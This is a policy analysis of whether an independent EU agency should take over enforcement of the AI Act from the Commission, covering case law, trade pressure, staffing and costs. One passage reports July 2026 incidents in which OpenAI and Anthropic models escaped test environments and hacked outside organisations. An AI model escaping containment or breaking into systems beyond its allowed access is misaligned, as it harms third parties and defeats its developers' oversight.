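Although the Court has not settled the matter, legislators have already put ESMA in direct charge of supervising credit rating agencies and trade repositories, which keep records of derivatives trades. For each case, ESMA's executive director appoints an independent investigating officer. The Board of Supervisors, made up of the heads of the national regulators, then decides whether the company broke the rules and how much to fine it. The law on credit rating agencies lists the infringements and sets a range of basic fines, which ESMA adjusts using fixed coefficients.

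AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority created in 2024, will go further. It will select high-risk financial institutions and directly supervise 40 complex cross-border groups, according to Bruegel. It can investigate them, issue binding decisions and impose fines. Its chair and five independent full-time members decide on penalties, and the Commission cannot give it instructions. Companies can challenge either agency's decisions in the EU courts, which can annul them or change the size of a fine.

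These powers show what Parliament, the Council and the Commission now consider lawful, but not whether the Court agrees. AMLA should be fully operational around mid-2028, and no court can review its fines until it has imposed one. The Court's 2014 ruling in ESMA's favour concerned short selling, not the agency's power to fine.

### How far commentators think the limits have moved

In the Bruegel paper, Mariniello argues that the 2014 judgment significantly relaxed *Meroni* and that AMLA's creation confirmed the change. He would let an agency use bounded discretion but not set precedents that amount to rule-making. He sees less legal risk in an agency for the AI Act than in one for the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant online platforms. The AI Act is mainly a product law, so the enforcer largely checks whether products meet set requirements. Enforcing the Digital Markets Act is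 closer to competition policy, where the treaty gives the Commission its powers.

That comparison works best for duties such as recording how a developer trained its model. In a footnote, Mariniello accepts that the duty to reduce systemic risk is more general and may involve some discretion. This exception is important because systemic risk is a large part of what an AI agency would supervise. His legal argument also leaves out the Banco Popular judgment.

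Zenner and Koomen also think that bounded discretion is enough if an agency's powers are "technically defined, objectively triggered, and fully reviewable". They are less consistent about the legal risk. They call rival plans for independent authorities "constitutionally fragile" without treaty change, yet their own agency would have the same kind of power to investigate and fine. They would create it by converting an existing executive agency, which may make it more politically acceptable, but it would still need a new founding law, and the Court would presumably apply the same test to it.

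Zenner and Koomen report a more critical argument from Simoncini's 2025 paper *Eroding Meroni*, that the Court has approved a constitutional change that nobody made through a proper democratic choice. This objection concerns the legitimacy of powerful agencies, so it would stand even if the Court upheld all of them. Zenner and Koomen also cite a December 2024 article by Gollier and Morbée, whose title describes the Banco Popular judgment as a "revival" of the *Meroni* doctrine. ABLV came a year later and weakens the case for a general revival, but Banco Popular still governs decisions that resemble a resolution scheme.

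### The AI Act's powers, one by one

The AI Act gives the Commission six main powers over general-purpose models. No court has ruled on an AI agency, so the second column of the table is an analysis based on the judgments. The other two columns give the commentators' views.

| Power | Who could hold it | Mariniello | Zenner and Koomen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting documents | Agency alone | Technical | Agency |
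| Evaluating a model | Agency alone | Technical | Agency |
| Classing a model as posing systemic risk | Agency alone where the computing threshold settles it; otherwise tighter criteria | Discretionary | Commission |
| Judging whether mitigation is adequate | Agency, with tighter criteria | May be partly subjective | Agency, as part of infringement decisions |
| Ordering restriction or withdrawal | Agency with Commission approval, except in short emergencies | Technical if criteria are well defined | Agency |
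| Fining | Agency, with tighter criteria | Technical if criteria are well defined | Agency |

Decisions about documents and evaluation are legally easy to give to an agency. The AI Act lists much of what a developer must document, and it allows an evaluation when the documents are insufficient or when officials need to investigate systemic risk. Choosing the tests requires only technical judgement, and in 2014 the Court of Justice gave weight to ESMA's specialist expertise.

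**Classification.** An agency could easily apply the Act's computing threshold. It would need more judgement when a developer argues that its model is safe despite crossing the threshold, or when a model below the threshold might need to be treated like those above it. For models below the threshold, the Act lists criteria such as size, capabilities and number of users, but does not set their weights. Legislators could fix the weights or leave these cases to the Commission. Zenner and Koomen would leave all classification to the Commission, for what they call institutional and political reasons. The law may not require this, since AMLA has the power to select the companies it supervises. Only the Commission could change the threshold itself, because the Act provides for such changes through delegated acts, which the treaty allows only the Commission to adopt.

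The Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, including harm to public health, security and fundamental rights, but sets no acceptable level of risk. If an agency decided how much of that harm to tolerate in return for a useful model, it would be balancing competing aims much as the SRB does in a resolution scheme. The EFSA model could avoid this by having the Commission or legislators set the acceptable level and the agency judge whether a developer's evidence met it. But AI models change so quickly that criteria precise enough to satisfy the Court might soon be out of date.

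The power to restrict or withdraw a model looks the most like a resolution scheme, because taking a widely used model off the market could disrupt businesses in every member state. Requiring Commission approval would be safer, and the Commission would need the power to change the agency's order as well as block it. To challenge an order, the developer would then probably have to sue the Commission. For emergencies, legislators could copy the short-selling rules and let the agency impose a temporary restriction alone, subject to frequent review. ABLV also suggests that the agency could decide on its own not to restrict a model. Zenner and Koomen would go further and let their agency impose remedies without the Commission.

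When the Commission sets a fine within the Act's cap, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. These criteria leave more discretion than ESMA's scale for credit rating agencies, so an AI agency's fines would be easier to defend in court if the law set a scale like ESMA's. A fine for withholding documents would be fairly safe in court, but a fine for inadequate mitigation would depend on how clearly the law had defined "adequate".

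## Whether an agency would enforce the AI Act better than the Commission

The main argument for an agency is political, since the Commission both enforces the EU's digital laws, largely against American companies, and negotiates trade with the American government. In November 2025 the US demanded concessions on digital regulation in return for lower tariffs on European steel. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called this blackmail, according to Bruegel.

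Some reports suggest that the pressure has worked. Zenner and Koomen write that the Commission delayed decisions against Apple and Meta in 2025 after US tariff threats, and that its president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered the delay of a fine against Google in early 2026. Bertuzzi, in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, mentions media reports that the trade commissioner lobbied to delay a penalty on Google for fear of upsetting a trade truce. But the Commission did rule against Apple and Meta, and in July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). There is therefore better evidence that the Commission delays cases than that it drops them.

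In his Bruegel paper, Mariniello also worries about the opposite bias, that the Commission might punish foreign companies too harshly to help European ones. He found that the phrase "protect European" appeared in the Commission's material on digital and related policy about four times a year from 2000 to 2019, and 48 times a year from 2020 to 2025. This change in language may or may not affect how the Commission treats companies.

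### Trade threats as a game

Mariniello uses a game to explain how an agency would help. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against a US company, and the US chooses whether to impose tariffs. With illustrative numbers in place of his letters, enforcement adds 2 to the EU's payoff and subtracts 1 from the US's, and a trade war subtracts 3 from each.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not |
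|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −1, US −4 | EU 2, US −1 |
| **EU does not enforce** | EU −3, US −3 | EU 0, US 0 |

Without threats, the EU does better by enforcing whatever the US does, since its payoff is 2 rather than 0 in one case and −1 rather than −3 in the other. The US does better without tariffs whatever the EU does. The EU therefore enforces, and the US does not impose tariffs.

Now suppose the US commits to imposing tariffs whenever the EU enforces, even though the tariffs would hurt the US too. The EU then gets −1 if it enforces and 0 if it does not, so it chooses not to enforce. The US gets 0 instead of −1 and never has to impose the tariffs.

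If an agency enforced the Act, the Commission could not give way by calling off enforcement. That would remove the bottom row of the table. The US could then only choose between losing 1 and losing 4, and would gain nothing from tariffs. Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), also by Mariniello, calls this "burning the bridge".

### If the US retaliates anyway

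The argument works only if the US then drops its threat. If the US imposes the tariffs anyway, the EU gets −1 and would have been better off with a Commission that gave way. Mariniello accepted in 2025 that the US might still retaliate, but said the US would get nothing in return. The EU would still have to pay for the trade war.

With the numbers above, enforcing is better on average than giving way if the chance of retaliation is below two in three. If a trade war cost the EU ten times what it gained from enforcement, the chance would have to be below one in ten. A trade war with the US would probably cost far more than a single AI Act decision is worth, so the lower figure seems more realistic. But the game has only one round, and in practice a Commission that gives way once invites the next threat, so a firm commitment is worth more than calculated here.

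Mariniello expects the US to stop retaliating because of the cost to itself. But he also cites its 2025 tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico, which hurt American manufacturers, as evidence that the US carries out self-defeating threats. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president needed Congress's approval for such tariffs, but he can still retaliate against foreign measures that he considers discriminatory. After the Google fine, Donald Trump threatened tariffs and a trade investigation, according to AFP's *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine* (2026).

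A regulator's independence does not prevent foreign governments from threatening retaliation over its investigations. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened the United Kingdom with retaliation after Ofcom, the UK's independent communications regulator, opened an investigation into Elon Musk's social network X. Mariniello calls the threat empty because British ministers cannot stop Ofcom's investigations. Ministers could still ask Parliament to change the law that Ofcom enforces.

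The EU would have the same weakness. The US could still press the Commission, Parliament and governments to cut the agency's budget, narrow its founding law or weaken the AI Act. Mariniello's own examples of the Commission yielding to trade threats include suspending work on a digital levy in 2021 and dropping requirements from a cloud security scheme in 2024. Those were decisions about what the rules should be, so an independent enforcer would not have prevented them.

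The US can also put pressure on individuals. In August 2025 Trump threatened sanctions against officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal and harmful content online. In December the US imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former commissioner. An agency's board members would be just as exposed to such measures.

An agency would therefore protect individual cases from political pressure better than it would protect the rules themselves. This would still be useful because a trade negotiator can delay a fine without public notice, while weakening the law requires a public vote.

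### What research on independent regulators has found

Mariniello concedes that there is "little factual evidence so far" that the EU's enforcement tools need to be improved. He was writing in March 2026, when the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and had made only three infringement decisions under the DSA and the Digital Markets Act. Inaction is also hard to prove, because outsiders rarely know enough about a company to say that the Commission should have opened a case. His argument is therefore about the risk of biased enforcement and relies on studies of other regulators.

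The most relevant study he cites is by Koop and Hanretty (2018), who compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries. Authorities with more formal independence ranked higher for the perceived quality of their work, and so did larger authorities. But perceived quality partly reflects reputation, and the experts who judge regulators may think better of independent ones. Countries that give regulators independence may also have better public administration in general.

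Other studies are less encouraging. Ma (2010) found that real independence improved competition enforcement, but that independence on paper had no effect when governments kept some control. Guidi (2015) confirmed this. Koop and Jordana (2022) reviewed studies of utility and financial regulators, which tended to find either a clear benefit or no significant effect.

Mariniello also cites Lambert (2019), who found that US banking regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement action against banks that lobbied them. He uses this as evidence that interference does harm. However, some of those regulators, such as the Federal Reserve, are independent of the government, so the finding also suggests that companies can influence an independent agency directly.

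Zenner and Koomen try to make their agency independent in practice. Its chair would serve five years, renewable once, and governments could remove the chair only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Serving politicians and senior Commission officials could not apply. Fees from companies would supplement the agency's funding from the EU budget. But the Commission would draw up the list of candidates and governments would appoint the chair, so a chair who wanted a second term would have a reason to please both.

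### The Commission's record since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported that, under draft procedural rules, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year period in which the Commission can impose a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

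A serious incident happened before the powers took effect. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its competitor Anthropic then said its own models had hacked three other organisations during testing, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

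MEPs were unhappy with the response. Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Axel Voss, a German conservative and ally of von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said the EU would keep enforcing its rules.

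By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two MEPs, called on EU leaders to ensure that evaluations followed, with fines and removal from the market where necessary. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims. The demands listed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) do not include a European agency.

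An agency would have had the same legal difficulty as the Commission with the July incidents, because only legislators can change what the AI Act covers. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it may not cover a model that escapes during a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt.

Four months is also too short to judge the Commission. The Commission took more than two years to reach its first infringement decision under the DSA, against X in December 2025. Zenner and Koomen would give their agency legal deadlines for each stage of a case, modelled on the limits of 12 to 15 months that legislators adopted in 2025 for cross-border data protection cases. Legislators could set the same deadlines for the Commission.

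### Which agency, and for which laws

In 2025 Mariniello argued for moving the Commission's digital enforcement powers to an independent authority, but in 2026 he recommended an agency only for the DSA, because he thinks its link to free speech exposes it to the most political pressure. He would leave enforcement of the AI Act with the Commission for now, partly because the Act's rules are unstable. Legislators added the duties for general-purpose models late, and the Commission proposed amendments before the Act was fully in force. He also expects the Commission's AI proposals to get worse if it loses the AI Office staff who help write them.

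Zenner and Koomen would have the agency enforce the AI Act from the start. They propose a forum in 2027 to coordinate existing regulators. The EU would then turn HaDEA, an executive agency that runs health and digital spending programmes, into a Digital Enforcement Agency as part of its 2028–2034 budget. HaDEA already has offices in Brussels and working systems for personnel and accounting, and few people would fight to keep its present role. The Commission would still decide which companies and models fall under the strictest rules. A government that wanted to protect a company could therefore press the Commission not to designate it, although the AI Act's computing threshold leaves less room for this with the largest models.

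Zenner and Koomen answer Mariniello's point about stability by saying that the AI Act rules their agency would enforce will have applied for two years by 2028. That is a short time for a law on such a fast-changing technology, and legislators last amended the Act in June 2026. A better answer is that an agency takes years to set up, so today's rules are weak evidence of what the rules will be like when it opens.

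The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, proposes a European Digital Agency that could take over the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the rules on general-purpose models. The agency would work with merged national regulators, much as the European Central Bank supervises banks with national authorities.

Zenner heads Voss's office, though he writes in a personal capacity, so the plan and Voss's criticism of the Commission are not entirely independent of each other. CERRE's members help fund it, and Zenner and Koomen note that several are companies the agency would supervise. Those companies may want a more predictable regulator, as Zenner and Koomen suggest large technology companies might, but they may also hope for a weaker one.

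National governments are divided. Ministers from 13 countries discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, though such a regulator would not have to be independent, and France has accused the Commission of being too timid with American companies. But governments have often resisted giving up their own regulators' powers or paying for a new EU body. Zenner and Koomen cite Ireland, where most of the large American platforms are based, and Germany, which defends the powers of its federal and state authorities.

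### Staff, cost and time

Zenner and Koomen base their staffing estimate on AMLA, the anti-money-laundering authority, which expects to employ just over 400 people to supervise 40 financial groups, or about ten people per group. They expect the part of their proposed agency that deals with AI models and data to cover 10 to 14 companies, so it would need up to 140 people.

The AI Office has far fewer people working on the safety of advanced models. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates these models at 36 people, and a New York Times report that Uuk summarised in October put it at about 40.

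These figures are not directly comparable. The 140 people would also enforce parts of the EU's data protection and data-sharing laws. AMLA's total includes managers, lawyers and support staff, and only half of its employees will supervise companies directly. At five supervisors per company, 14 companies would need 70 people. The 36 to 40 people are one unit of the AI Office, which has more than 140 staff, and some of the others also work on enforcement. The office was also adding 38 people in July. A fairer estimate of the gap is about 30 people, not 100, but this assumes that an AI developer takes as much work to supervise as a large bank, and nobody knows yet whether that is true.

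Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends a higher target of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

The Commission could hire these people without an agency if it had the money. Fees could help, since AI developers currently pay none for their supervision. The Commission already charges the largest online platforms an annual fee under the DSA, and legislators could introduce one for AI developers whether or not they create an agency. An agency's advantage is that it could keep the fees in its own budget.

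The agency Zenner and Koomen propose would have 450 to 500 staff in total. ECHA, the chemicals agency, had a budget of about €232,000 per member of staff in 2025. At that rate, the new agency would cost roughly €105–116 million a year. The Commission already has or plans to have about 350 of the posts, so the additional spending would be for the other 100 to 150, at about €23–35 million a year.

The time needed to set up an agency is a bigger problem. Mariniello expects it to take three to four years, judging by AMLA. If legislators adopted Zenner and Koomen's plan in 2028, the agency would be fully working in 2031 or 2032, perhaps sooner if using HaDEA's offices and systems saved time. If they waited for the Commission's 2029 report and then took two years to agree on a law, the agency wouldn't be fully working until 2034 or 2035. In the meantime, the Commission would have to supervise several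 more generations of AI models with staff who knew their jobs were about to move.

### Keeping policy and enforcement together

Commission officials argue that people who enforce a law learn where it fails and can help rewrite it. This matters more for AI than for most products, because legislators will probably have to amend the Act often. The officials investigating the July incidents, for example, are well placed to say how the exemption for testing should change. An agency could advise the Commission on new rules, as EFSA and EMA do, but Mariniello warns that an outside body tends to lose influence over legislation.

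Zenner and Koomen reply that being in the same institution has not made the Commission's teams work well together. They say the AI Office and the teams for the DSA and the Digital Markets Act have struggled to coordinate on shared problems such as deepfakes. They propose putting all three into one agency, which would keep the enforcers together but separate them from the people who write the laws.

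An agency for only one of the laws could make coordination worse. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, while the AI Act covers the model behind it. Under Mariniello's plan, the DSA agency would supervise the service and the AI Office would supervise the model. An agency for the AI Act alone would also split this work, leaving the service with the Commission. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, whose work Uuk summarises, sees the division between the Commission's two teams as the main remaining gap and recommends that they connect their risk assessments. They could do so more easily while both work for the Commission.
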